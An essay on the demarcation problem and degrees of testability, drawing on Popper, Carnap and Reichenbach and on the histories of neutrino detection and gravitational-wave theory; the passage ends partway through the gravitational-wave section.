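# Can a theory that cannot be tested today still be empirical science?

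## What "testable" can mean

A theory is testable if observation or experiment could show its consequences to be right or wrong. Most scientists think a theory must be testable to be scientific. But some theories in physics and the study of consciousness make claims that no existing instrument can check, and a few have been in that position for decades. Whether they count as empirical science depends on what "testable" means. It may mean only that someone can conceive of an observation that would refute the theory. A stricter meaning may also require that the laws of nature permit the test, that someone can design the apparatus, or that a laboratory can build it now.

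The dispute is part of the demarcation problem, the question of what separates empirical science from mathematics and metaphysics, which nobody expects to settle by experiment, and from pseudoscience, whose followers claim empirical support it lacks. The philosopher Karl Popper published the best-known answer in the 1930s. His criterion concerns the logic of a theory, not the equipment available to test it, though many who appeal to the criterion overlook this.

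### Popper's criterion

Popper came to the problem in 1919, while considering claims by followers of Freud, Adler and Marx that their theories rested on experience. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) recalls an example he used at the time. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. A follower of Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since each man may have needed to prove to himself that he dared to act. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory could not explain, though he later conceded that this was too strong for some parts of Freud's work. He concluded that confirming cases gave a theory little support if nothing could have counted against it.

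The criterion that he drew from this needs two terms. A basic statement reports a particular event at a particular place and time. One of Popper's examples is the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. A potential falsifier of a theory is a basic statement that contradicts it. Popper gives the full definition in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959). Take the class B of all possible basic statements, true and false alike, and collect the ones that contradict a theory T:

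F(T) = { b in B : b contradicts T }

T is falsifiable, and therefore empirical, if F(T), the set of basic statements that contradict T, contains some basic statements but not all of them. The second condition excludes self-contradictory theories, which contradict every basic statement and so single out none.

"All swans are white" meets the criterion even though the report from the Volksgarten is false, because the criterion requires only that a contradicting report exist as a possible statement. Einstein's equivalence principle, under which a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to its weight, also meets it, although every attempt to refute the principle has failed. "All human actions are selfish" does not, because a believer can always suppose a hidden selfish motive behind a generous act. The bare claim that some ceremony, performed exactly right, will make the devil appear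 also fails, because the celebrant of any unsuccessful ceremony may have left out an essential step.

Popper requires only that an event contradicting the theory be logically possible, and that it be logically possible for someone to observe it. He says explicitly that falsifiability in this sense does not mean that anyone can carry out a falsification in practice. A theory that nobody can test today may therefore be empirical science by his standard. However, this standard does not help us distinguish a theory that will be tested by experiment in ten years from one that never will be.

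Popper distinguishes falsifiability from falsification, which is the decision to treat a theory as refuted. He held that no such decision is ever conclusive. Scientists also need a reproducible effect that contradicts the theory, not just a few stray observations. His favourite illustration is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf and found that about one in twenty thousand came back. Under J. J. Thomson's model, which spread the atom's positive charge evenly through its volume, this result was logically possible but extremely unlikely. Ernest Rutherford gave up the model anyway and proposed the atomic nucleus.

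One reason for the uncertainty is that no theory yields a prediction on its own. To predict a planet's position from Newton's mechanics, an astronomer must add where the planet was last month, which other bodies pull on it, and how the telescope and the atmosphere bend its light. The prediction follows from the theory, the starting conditions and the auxiliary assumptions together, so if the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of the three is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and Popper accepts that observation can refute only whole systems of theories and that blaming any one member is always a conjecture. Experimenters improve the conjecture by varying the instruments and by choosing tests in which two rival theories rely on the same auxiliary assumptions. Popper's rules of method forbid ad hoc changes, which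 save a theory from a failed prediction without adding anything new to test. Auxiliary assumptions can also make a theory testable. Newton's absolute space had no observable consequences within his mechanics, but it gained some when physicists combined it with the wave theory of light. They could then read Albert Michelson's failure to find any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light as a refutation.

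### Which "possible"?

Logical possibility is the weakest kind of possibility, and philosophers worked out stronger kinds in a related debate about meaning. The Vienna Circle, a discussion group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists active in the 1920s, held that a sentence has meaning only if there is some way to verify it in experience. Popper rejected this, along with the common belief that he had merely replaced "verify" with "falsify". "All ravens are black" is falsifiable, but its denial, "somewhere, at some time, there is a raven that is not black", is not, because no amount of searching could rule it out. If falsifiability were a test of meaning, negating a meaningful sentence could make it meaningless. Still, anyone who ties meaning to the possibility of verification has to say which kind of possibility they mean, and the same distinctions apply to testing.

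Moritz Schlick, the Circle's central figure, defined verifiability in terms of logical possibility. On his account "rivers flow uphill" is verifiable because a river flowing uphill involves no contradiction. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, agreed that the sentence is testable but thought Schlick had given the wrong reason. For Carnap, a sentence is testable if the checking is possible, whether or not the fact it describes is. Surveyors can check the sentence by walking along rivers with levelling instruments, which the laws of nature permit even though they forbid rivers to flow uphill. The distinction matters because a theory may be false, even physically absurd, and still have a feasible test.

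The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), distinguished verifiability in practice from verifiability in principle. His example, borrowed from Schlick, was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. No rocket could yet take him there to look, but the claim was verifiable in principle because he knew what he would have to see. In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side, and the first images seemed to show a mountain range, which Soviet scientists named. Later probes showed that the supposed range was a set of bright streaks of debris thrown out by craters. The far side does have mountains, but the error shows how an auxiliary assumption, here about how to read a blurred photograph, can fail when a claim is tested.

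"In principle" can mean several things. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, distinguished technical, physical and logical possibility. Something is technically possible if people have the power to do it, physically possible if it conforms to the laws of physics, whether or not people can do it, and logically possible if it involves no contradiction. Norton (2022), in *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism*, goes through the examples. A bridge across the Atlantic and a visit to the Moon were physically possible, though far beyond the engineering of 1938. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible but not physically possible, because it would violate the conservation of energy. A four-cornered circle is impossible in all three senses.

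Reichenbach also considered the temperature inside the Sun. Measuring it as one measures the temperature of a room is logically possible but physically impossible. Solar physicists can still estimate it and attach a probability to the estimate, and Reichenbach thought this was enough to give a claim about the temperature meaning. So when one way of checking a claim is physically impossible, another may still be possible.

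### Carnap's definitions

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, took the analysis furthest. He used four terms and built the last two from the first two.

A property is *observable* for a person if that person can, in suitable circumstances, decide after a few observations whether a thing has it. Red is observable for someone with normal colour vision but not for someone who is colour-blind. The strength of an electric field is not observable for anyone, because measuring it takes instruments, and many earlier observations to establish that they are the right ones. Carnap admits that the boundary is arbitrary and draws it sharply only for convenience.

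A property is *realizable* for a person if that person can, in suitable circumstances, bring it about. Carnap could heat a thing to 100 °C, or carry a piece of iron to a given spot. He wrote in 1936 that a substance with a refractive index of 10 was not realizable, because nobody then knew how to produce one. What is realizable depends on what people can do at a given date, so anything Carnap defines in terms of it will change as technology does. His example is now partly out of date. In 2011 Muhan Choi and colleagues reported an artificial material with an index above 30, though for terahertz waves and not for visible light.

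A sentence is *confirmable* if its confirmation can be traced back, through any number of steps, to observable properties. We only need to know which observations would count for the sentence. We don't need to have made them or to know how to bring them about.

*Testable* asks for more, and here Carnap uses some simple logic. To introduce a property Q₃ that nobody can see directly, a scientist states a test condition Q₁ and a result Q₂:

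Q₁ → (Q₃ ↔ Q₂)

The formula means that if the test condition holds, the thing has the property exactly when the result appears. For example, let Q₁ be "someone has put a mercury thermometer into this liquid, stirred, and waited until the mercury stopped", let Q₂ be "the mercury stands at the mark 100", and let Q₃ be "this liquid is at 100 °C". The formula defines Q₃ only for things under test and leaves untested cases open. Carnap limited it this way because, in this logic, an if-then sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. If a scientist defined "soluble" as "if it is in water, it dissolves", everything that never gets wet would count as soluble.

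The formula describes a method of testing only if the result Q₂ is observable or already testable and the condition Q₁ is realizable. A sentence is testable if it is confirmable and every property it mentions is either observable or has been introduced by a chain of such formulas. Some confirmable sentences are not testable.

Carnap gives a medical example. Suppose doctors can recognise a disease but do not know how to cause it. Some patients develop a particular symptom and others never do, and this difference matters for the course of the illness. Doctors may then want to divide everyone, including healthy people, into those who would show the symptom if they fell ill and those who would not. Let Q₁ be having the disease, Q₂ the symptom, and Q₃ the disposition to show it. For a healthy person, the formula gives no evidence about Q₃. Doctors can only wait until she falls ill, if she ever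 does, and see whether she develops the symptom. The claim that she has the disposition is therefore confirmable but not testable, and Carnap insists that such a concept can still be useful in empirical research.

The concept can later become testable. Doctors may learn to produce the disease, which would make Q₁ realizable. Carnap describes another route that does not require producing it. Suppose that all the patients who showed the symptom have a certain chemical property in their blood, and that those who did not show it lack the property. Doctors can then propose a law that the disposition and the blood property always occur together, and use a blood test to determine whether a healthy person has the disposition. The law is itself a conjecture, so the test could give wrong results if the law is false.

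### Four grades of possible test

Together, these distinctions give four grades of testability. A test is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the known laws of nature allow it, whatever it would take to carry out. A physically possible test is also designable if someone can specify the apparatus from known principles and estimate its sources of error, even if nobody has built it. A test is practicable if it needs only equipment, money and time that are available now.

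"Designable" is a working label coined here for the cases that follow. It covers the ground between two of Reichenbach's categories that are far apart: "the laws of physics do not forbid it" and "people can do it". A thought experiment shows at most that a test is physically possible. A design also specifies the noise, the size of the signal and the required purity of the materials, which gives other people specific details to criticise.

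| Grade | A test that reached this grade and no higher | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Holding a thermometer at the centre of the Sun | A revision of the known laws of nature |
| Physically possible | Photographing the Moon's far side, in Newton's day | A new principle, or a worked-out use of an old one |
| Designable | The same photograph, shortly before Luna 3 flew | Engineering, money, time |
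| Practicable | The same photograph, in October 1959 | Loss of equipment or funds |

The scale is nested. Every practicable test is designable, every designable test is physically possible, and every physically possible test is logically possible. The borders are not always sharp. When Ayer wrote in 1936, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had long since published the equation for a rocket's speed, but nobody had specified a craft that could steer round the Moon, take a picture and send it home. Whether Ayer's test was designable by then depends on how much detail a design needs.

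Each grade describes a test, and a theory may have several tests at different grades. The phrase "testable in principle" can refer to more than one grade. When Popper writes "falsifiable in principle", he means that falsification is logically possible. A physicist who defends a theory with the same words usually means that the laws of nature permit the experiment, and a listener may well conclude that somebody knows how to do it.

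### Comte's stars and Popper's atoms

A mistake by the French philosopher Auguste Comte is the standard warning against confusing the grades of testability. In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), he wrote that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never, by any means, be able to study their chemical composition. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff studied the chemical composition of the Sun.

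Kirchhoff worked in Heidelberg with the chemist Robert Bunsen. Sunlight spread out by a prism shows hundreds of fine dark lines, which Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped in 1814. A flame containing common salt gives off bright yellow light at the same position as one pair of these lines. Kirchhoff sent sunlight through such a flame. When the sunlight was weak, the flame's bright lines filled in the dark ones, but when it was strong, the dark lines grew darker. He inferred that sodium vapour absorbs the same colours it emits, and that the Sun's atmosphere must therefore contain sodium. Within a few years William Huggins and William Miller were identifying elements in the stars.

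In 1835 nobody could have designed the test, because the rule that connects spectral lines with elements was unknown. No law of nature forbade the analysis, and astronomers already had the equipment: telescopes, prisms and Fraunhofer's map. Comte took the absence of any conceivable design for a permanent barrier, probably because he pictured chemistry as something done to a sample on a bench. Once the rule was found, the test became practicable almost at once. Similarly, in Carnap's blood test, a new law made it possible to test for a property that no one could observe directly.

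The example shows that failing to think of a way is weak evidence that there is none, but not that every untested theory will eventually become testable. Comte's prediction is famous partly because it failed so thoroughly. Many equally confident denials have held up very well, such as the claim that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, and these rest on known laws rather than a shortage of ideas.

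Atomism also became testable, but for a different reason. The idea that matter consists of particles too small to see goes back to Leucippus and Democritus in the fifth century BC. Popper classes it as metaphysics at least until Amedeo Avogadro's work in the early nineteenth century, because no observation could have counted against it. If someone looked for the particles and found none, an atomist could always reply that they were too small to find that way. This changed because atomists estimated the size of a molecule, not because microscopes improved. The estimate could be wrong, and it more or less ruled out the reply that the particles were smaller still.

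Early atomism failed at the first of these grades because no possible report contradicted it, so scientists could not design a test. That is worse than making definite predictions but lacking the apparatus to check them. Critics who call both kinds of theory "untestable" confuse a fault in the theory with a limit of the available equipment. Popper did not think the fault fatal. He called early atomism a research programme that told scientists what sort of explanation to look for, and he credited it with more influence on science than many testable theories. He thought it very risky to dismiss such an idea out of hand, as the physicist Ernst Mach did with atoms.

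Popper's wording is not quite uniform here. In *The Path of Science*, the closing section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he describes a metaphysical system as one for which no crucial experiment "can be designed", and says that an idea becomes scientific only when it has become possible to decide empirically between it and a rival. Read strictly, this requires a test that can be designed, not merely a conceivable report. The context supports a milder reading, since he attributes the missing experiment to the lack of any new testable statement. But scientists who quote Popper in support of the stronger demand have some basis for it in his text.

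### Is there a line worth drawing?

Physicists agree that theories must be testable but disagree about what that means. In *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, a historian's contribution to the debate over string theory and multiple universes, Kragh (2017) finds one point of agreement, that a test with present or foreseeable instruments is preferable, and lists eight questions on which physicists disagree.

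Several of these questions concern what can count as a test. Is it enough that a theory be testable in principle, for example by a thought experiment? Must its predictions be direct and precise, or are indirect tests and probabilistic predictions enough? Can a check of mathematical consistency replace an observation? How much weight should physicists give to a consequence they find too bizarre to accept? Other questions concern when to demand a test and how to weigh the results against other merits. How early in a theory's life may critics reasonably demand a test? Is an easily tested theory that explains little better than an untestable one that explains a great deal? Should predicting a new fact count for more than explaining a known one?

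The four grades help with only the first question. Popper's definitions settle another for those who accept them. A consistent theory divides all possible statements into those it contradicts and those it allows. A falsifiable theory does the same for possible reports of observation. *Falsifiability* therefore treats consistency and falsifiability as separate requirements, and a theory can be consistent without contradicting any possible observation. Passing a consistency check may be difficult and may justifiably raise a physicist's confidence, but it cannot replace an experiment. On timing, the history of atomism suggests patience, but a span of more than two thousand years gives funding committees little practical guidance.

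Kragh is wary of drawing general rules from such episodes. He describes a 1980s project that compared sixteen historical cases with philosophers' rules about how science develops. He judges that it established no worthwhile method, partly because choosing different cases would have changed the result. The same caution applies to any argument based on the neutrino or Comte.

One of that project's editors, the American philosopher Larry Laudan, had by then argued that philosophers should drop the demarcation problem. In "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983), he reasoned that a usable criterion must state conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, and that the activities people call science are too varied for that. He objected that falsifiability counts any claim definite enough to be false as scientific, including the claim that the Earth is flat. Laudan concluded that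 calling a claim "unscientific" does little more than express disapproval, and that philosophers should ask instead how well the evidence supports it.

Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, makes a similar case with new examples. Nineteenth-century flat-earth theory implied enormous distances between the southern tips of Africa and South America, which sailors could check. Dowsing, the search for underground water with a stick, makes predictions that experimenters have tested in the field. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences said that creation science allowed no meaningful test. But in 2008 the Academy and the Institute of Medicine answered creationists by describing evolutionary pathways to the eye and the bacterial flagellum, and so, as Norton points out, treated the creationists' claim as falsifiable. Norton also argues that the criterion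 excludes respectable science. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, a defender of this assumption can answer any irregularity by appealing to a larger scale.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Popper, who never offered falsifiability as a mark of quality. He counts Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom as empirical although it is false, and he could say the same of the flat-Earth theory, which observations can test and have refuted. Flat-earthers who explain away every measurement break his rules of method, which are separate from falsifiability. The claim that the universe is uniform resembles early atomism. "Uniform on some scale or other" excludes nothing, but once cosmologists name the scale, observations could contradict the claim. Other philosophers have attacked Laudan's starting point. Massimo Pigliucci replied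 in 2013 that people use many concepts well without conditions of the kind Laudan demanded, and that "science" may be one of them.

Laudan is right that calling a theory scientific does not make it credible, and that evidence should decide what people believe. His advice is less useful for a theory that nobody can yet test, because there is no direct evidence to weigh. Physicists still have to decide whether to work on the theory, which is a different decision from whether to believe it. For that they need to know what observation would count against the theory, and whether what prevents it is a law of nature, the lack of an experimental design, or the cost of the machine.

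## The neutrino: a particle declared undetectable and detected 26 years after it was proposed

The neutrino is a particle with no electric charge and almost no mass. The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed it in 1930 to explain why energy seemed to disappear in one kind of radioactivity. Although detecting it was always physically possible, two leading theorists calculated in 1934 that nobody would be able to observe it. A team working beside a nuclear reactor detected it in 1956.

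### The missing energy

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and becomes a nucleus of a neighbouring element. The nuclei before and after have definite energies, so the electron should carry off the difference, the same amount every time. Alpha particles behave in roughly this way, and Franklin explains in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* that most physicists at first expected beta electrons to do the same. In 1914, however, James Chadwick found that the electrons have a continuous range of energies up to a maximum.

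Perhaps each electron started with the full amount and lost some of it on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster in Cambridge checked this by sealing a radioactive form of bismuth in a calorimeter, a device that measures heat, with walls thick enough to absorb the lost energy. If every decay released the maximum, the calorimeter should have registered more than a million electronvolts per decay. It registered 344,000, give or take 40,000. Fidecaro (2014) notes in *Bruno Pontecorvo and his inverse β process to detect neutrinos* that this is close to the electrons' average energy. Lise Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann confirmed the result in 1930, and Meitner showed that gamma rays were not carrying away the missing energy.

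Brown (1978), in *The idea of the neutrino*, describes two explanations for the energy that seemed to be missing in beta decay. Niels Bohr was willing to suppose that energy is conserved only on average, over many decays. Pauli proposed that energy is conserved in every decay and that a neutral particle, emitted with the electron, carries the rest of it.

Pauli set out his idea in December 1930, in an *Open letter to the group of radioactive people at the Gauverein meeting* in Tübingen, and called it a "desperate remedy". Physicists then recognised only two constituents of matter, the proton and the electron, and did not welcome a third. Pauli also hoped to explain the spin of the nitrogen nucleus. On the accepted model this nucleus held 14 protons and 7 electrons, and an odd number of such particles could not produce the spin that experimenters had measured. Extra neutral particles inside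 the nucleus would make the number even. Pauli was wrong that the nucleus contained these particles. The neutron, which Chadwick discovered in 1932, explained nitrogen's spin, and in Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay the nucleus creates the neutrino at the moment of decay.

According to a much-repeated story, Pauli told a friend that he had done a terrible thing by postulating a particle that nobody could detect. The science writer Adam Becker, in an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, repeats the remark but adds that Pauli's letters show he did not really believe it. The Tübingen letter supports Becker, because in it Pauli asked the experimenters how likely they were to find evidence for the particle. He guessed that it could pass through matter about as well as a gamma ray, or ten times better, and worried that if it existed, somebody would probably have seen it already.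 A later calculation led to the firm claim that nobody could detect it.

### The estimate of 1934

If a nucleus can create a neutrino, it should also be able to absorb one and emit an electron or its positive counterpart, a positron. In *The "Neutrino"*, a letter to *Nature*, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls (1934) estimated how often this happens in terms of the cross-section σ, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutrino.

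They reasoned that a nucleus that emits neutrinos slowly must also absorb them rarely, so σ = A/t, where t is the lifetime of a nucleus that emits neutrinos of the same energy. The quantity A must have the units of an area multiplied by a time. The longest length and time that could be relevant, they argued, were the ones that quantum theory associates with the electron's mass m, namely ħ/mc and ħ/mc², where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. This gives an upper limit:

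σ < (ħ/mc)² × (ħ/mc²) / t = ħ³ / (m³c⁴t)

The length is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ centimetres and the time about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. For neutrinos of 2.3 million electronvolts, t is about 180 seconds, so

σ < (3.9 × 10⁻¹¹)² × (1.3 × 10⁻²¹) / 180 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴ cm²

A cubic centimetre of water contains about 7 × 10²² hydrogen nuclei, which are single protons. The average distance that a neutrino travels through water before one of them absorbs it is therefore at least

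1 / (7 × 10²² × 10⁻⁴⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ cm ≈ 10¹⁶ km

That is about 1,500 light years of water. Bethe and Peierls gave the same figure, 10¹⁶ kilometres, for solid matter.

Bethe and Peierls called it "absolutely impossible" to observe the reaction with neutrinos from nuclear decays. They also wrote, more cautiously, that if neutrinos interact in no other way, there is "no practically possible way" of observing them. Their calculation supports only the more cautious claim, because it shows that the reaction is extremely rare but still possible. In the terms of the previous section, the test was physically possible, but nobody could design it.

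If the neutrino behaved like a tiny magnet, it would also interact by knocking electrons out of atoms as it passed. Jarlskog, in *Birth of the neutrino, from Pauli to the Reines-Cowan experiment*, describes how Maurice Nahmias looked for this effect in Holborn station on the London Underground, where the ground overhead blocked many cosmic rays. He put about a metre of lead around strong radioactive sources and found nothing above the background. In 1936 Bethe and Robert Bacher wrote that detectors would have to become at least 10¹³ times more sensitive to register the absorption of a neutrino.

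### Was it an ad hoc rescue?

Pauli's particle looks like an ad hoc change that adds nothing new to test, which Popper's rules forbid. Energy was missing, and Pauli proposed an unseen particle that carried exactly the missing amount.

But Pauli's proposal and Bohr's predicted different spectra for the most energetic electrons. If energy is conserved only on average, as Bohr suggested, some electrons should carry more energy than the nucleus releases, and the spectrum should tail off gradually. If the electron shares a fixed amount of energy with a second particle, as Pauli proposed, no electron can exceed that amount and the spectrum should end sharply. Pauli considered this the decisive test. In 1933 he saw support for his particle in the sharp limits that Bernice Sargent had measured at Cambridge. The same year, Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that the limit equals the energy difference between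 the nuclei before and after the decay.

A sharp limit counts against the idea that energy is conserved only on average, but Ellis and Mott pointed out that it does not rule out energy vanishing in most decays and never appearing from nowhere. Pauli rejected this because the process could then run in only one direction in time. He also saw no reason why beta decay should conserve electric charge but not energy.

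Momentum provided another test, because a nucleus that emits an unseen particle should recoil in a way that the electron alone cannot explain. The simplest case is a nucleus that absorbs one of its own atom's electrons, because then only a neutrino comes out. Gian-Carlo Wick predicted this kind of decay from Fermi's theory in 1934. In 1942 James Allen observed the recoil of lithium nuclei formed when beryllium decayed in this way. *The formalism of neutrino oscillations* (2018) counts this observation as evidence for the neutrino.

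By 1934 the neutrino hypothesis was not ad hoc in Popper's sense, because together with Fermi's theory it made several predictions that could have failed, even though nobody knew how to detect the particle. Bohr withdrew his doubts about the conservation laws in 1936.

Still, many physicists relied on the neutrino without being sure that it existed. *Detecting the Neutrino* (Arns 2001) quotes H. Richard Crane's 1948 review of the evidence. Crane thought that nearly all his colleagues used the neutrino when they reasoned about beta decay, though not all of them would say they believed in it. He thought the mystery would remain until somebody detected a neutrino at a distance from the nucleus that had emitted it. Bethe and Bacher had expected the recoil to settle the matter, but Crane's demand seems reasonable. The recoil experiments showed that energy and momentum go missing together, in the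 proportions that a light particle would carry away. A sceptic could accept those proportions and still deny that anything had left the nucleus. But if nothing had left it, it would be much harder to explain why a proton several metres from the source had turned into a neutron.

In 1949 the American physicist Luis Alvarez said that if a failed search showed the cross-section to be below 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres, physicists would have to re-examine the whole theory and might have to discard it.

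### The detection

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and first planned to use a bomb. A 20-kiloton explosion would release a burst of neutrinos while their detector, about 40 metres away, fell freely for two seconds down an evacuated shaft. Days later, when the surface radioactivity had died down, they would dig up the record. Work on the shaft had begun when, in the autumn of 1952, they realised that a reactor would also serve. Uranium splits into fragments that undergo beta decay, so a running reactor emits neutrinos continuously. (Strictly, these are antineutrinos, but the difference does not matter here.)

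Reines and Cowan had to distinguish the signals of a reactor's neutrinos from those of cosmic rays over months of data. When a proton absorbs an antineutrino, it turns into a neutron and emits a positron. The positron soon meets an electron, and the two annihilate into a pair of gamma rays that fly off in opposite directions. The neutron drifts for a few microseconds until a cadmium nucleus captures it and emits more gamma rays. The experimenters therefore looked for two bursts of gamma rays a few microseconds apart, each with the right energy.

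Their first attempt, in 1953 at a reactor in Hanford, Washington, was inconclusive. They counted 2.55 events a minute with the reactor on and 2.14 with it off, a difference only about twice its uncertainty. Cowan wrote in a laboratory notebook that they had not proved anything.

In 1956 they set up a larger detector in an underground room beside a reactor at Savannah River, South Carolina, with eleven metres of concrete between it and the reactor core. Two tanks, each holding 200 litres of water and dissolved cadmium chloride, lay between three tanks of a liquid that gives off light when gamma rays strike it. *Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012) puts the flux at about 10¹³ antineutrinos per square centimetre per second. The expected rate follows by multiplication:

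rate = flux × number of protons × cross-section

The 400 litres of water held about 2.8 × 10²⁸ hydrogen nuclei, and in 1956 theorists put the cross-section at about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. So

10¹³ × 2.8 × 10²⁸ × 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ ≈ 0.017 per second, or about 60 an hour

Although neutrinos travel many light years on average before reacting, a few will react inside a tank if enough of them cross it. By comparison, physicists in 1934 could have had a source with the activity of a gram of radium (3.7 × 10¹⁰ decays a second). With that source ten centimetres from a litre of water, the same formula gives about one reaction in 250 years, even if every neutrino had enough energy to react.

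Cowan, Reines and colleagues (1956), in *Detection of the Free Neutrino*, reported 2.88 ± 0.22 events an hour that depended on the reactor, about three times the background. The count was far below 60 because the apparatus missed most of the reactions. The team then tried to make the signal behave in ways that only neutrinos could explain:

- They replaced some of the water with heavy water, which halved the number of ordinary hydrogen nuclei, and the rate fell by half.
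- When they took out the cadmium, the signal disappeared. When they doubled it, the delay between the flashes changed as predicted.
- The first flash had the same energy spectrum as flashes from a known source of positrons dissolved in the tank.
- They stacked bags of wet sawdust around the shield, at least 30 inches thick. This would have cut a signal from stray neutrons to about a tenth, but the rate did not fall measurably.

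In June 1956 Reines and Cowan sent Pauli a telegram with the news. He replied: "Everything comes to him who knows how to wait."

Both the telegram and the published article also cited the agreement between the measured and theoretical cross-sections. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because both values later changed. The theoretical value roughly doubled after physicists discovered in 1957 that beta decay distinguishes left from right. When Reines and Cowan published a fuller analysis of the same data in 1960, their measured value had doubled too, to 12 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how many neutrons the detector caught. Arns found that some physicists were still uneasy about the changing numbers decades later. He also notes that no other group soon repeated the experiment, but concludes from the laboratory notebooks that the 1956 detection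 rested on the paired flashes and the controls, which did not depend on the disputed figure.

Most physicists accepted the result at once. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) suggests that they welcomed it less enthusiastically than it deserved because they expected it, and points out that probably nobody would have attempted such an experiment without the theory. But the theory did not guarantee the outcome, because the rate might have stayed the same when the reactor shut down or when the heavy water went in.

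### What the forecast left out

In a 1996 interview, *Fermi postulates the beta-decay theory*, Bethe said that he and Peierls had been right about the only way to observe a neutrino but wrong that nobody would ever do it. The detection rate depends on the cross-section, the flux and the size of the target. The cross-section is a property of nature, and Bethe and Peierls estimated it well. The value that Reines and Cowan reported in 1960 is about ten times the 1934 limit, a modest error for an argument based mainly on units, and too small to have changed Bethe and Peierls's conclusion. But the flux and the size of the target depend on what people can build.

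Bethe and Peierls could not have known about the fission reactor when they wrote their 1934 letter. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Large detectors filled with light-emitting liquid came later still. Bethe and Peierls did consider whether more energetic neutrinos, from cosmic rays, would be easier to detect, but they did not work out how many neutrinos an experiment would need. That number would have told them how strong a source was required, though it would have been far stronger than any available. "Undetectable" would then have meant "undetectable with any source we know of", which is all that the calculation in their letter could show.

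Physicists can also use the number to estimate how much an experiment must improve. The Savannah River experiment had about 300,000 times the flux of the imaginary radium experiment and 400 times as much water. Physicists did not have to pay for most of that improvement, because the United States had built the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River to make material for nuclear weapons. A particle that interacts far more weakly than the neutrino would need a much larger improvement, and its detector would also have to distinguish it from neutrinos. Proposals to detect single gravitons face the same problem.

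## Gravitational waves: a detector designed on paper decades before it worked

Gravitational waves are ripples in the geometry of space that travel at the speed of light. Albert Einstein predicted them in 1916 from general relativity, his theory of gravity. For forty years after that, theorists disagreed about whether the theory predicted them. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out on paper how to build a detector and how large each source of error would be. It took another 43 years to build detectors that were sensitive enough, and two in the United States first recorded a wave in September 2015.

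### Einstein's estimate

In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and when masses move, the change in curvature spreads outwards as a gravitational wave. A passing wave stretches distances in one direction across its path and shrinks them in the perpendicular direction, then does the reverse. Physicists measure its strength by the strain h, the fraction by which a length changes.

In *Näherungsweise Integration der Feldgleichungen der Gravitation*, Einstein (1916) calculated how much energy moving masses lose to such waves. He concluded that the loss has "in all imaginable cases, a practically vanishing value", in the English translation, *Integration of Field Equations*. His formula contained an error. In *Gravitational Waves*, his paper of 1918, he corrected it except for a factor of two, which Arthur Eddington found in 1922. For two bodies in a circular orbit, the correct formula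 gives a radiated power of

P = (32/5) × η² × (c⁵/G) × (v/c)¹⁰

where v is the speed of one body relative to the other, G is Newton's gravitational constant, and η is the product of the two masses divided by the square of their sum. The factor c⁵/G is enormous, about 3.6 × 10⁵² watts. But the Earth moves at only a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and its η with the Sun is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the two together radiate about 200 watts.

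For two equal black holes circling at half the speed of light, the formula gives more than 10⁴⁹ watts, although it is only approximate at such speeds. Einstein had no reason to consider this case. In the same year, 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published the solution that describes a black hole, but physicists did not understand its meaning until much later. Like Bethe and Peierls with the neutrino, Einstein was roughly right about the strength of the effect but wrong about what sources would be available.

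### Did the theory predict waves at all?

Physicists can describe the same space with different coordinates, and if the coordinates wobble, stationary objects seem to move. In 1916, Einstein noticed that some of the gravitational waves in his theory carried no energy and vanished when he changed coordinates, so he called them "apparent". This raised the question of whether the other waves were real.

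Twenty years later, Einstein told Max Born in a letter that he and his assistant Nathan Rosen had shown that gravitational waves do not exist. Daniel Kennefick quotes the letter in *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*. The Physical Review received Einstein and Rosen's paper on 1 June 1936 and returned it on 23 July with a critical report, according to Physics Today's *Einstein versus the Physical Review*. The anonymous referee, Howard Robertson, had found that the problem was in their coordinates. Einstein angrily withdrew the paper. He later accepted that the argument had failed, but the version he published elsewhere still discussed the possibility that double stars do not emit gravitational waves, as Kennefick (2014) points out in *Relativistic Lighthouses*.

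Before anyone could design a test for gravitational waves, theorists had to agree on what a wave would do to a piece of apparatus. The neutrino had not posed this problem, because Pauli's critics knew what his particle was supposed to do.

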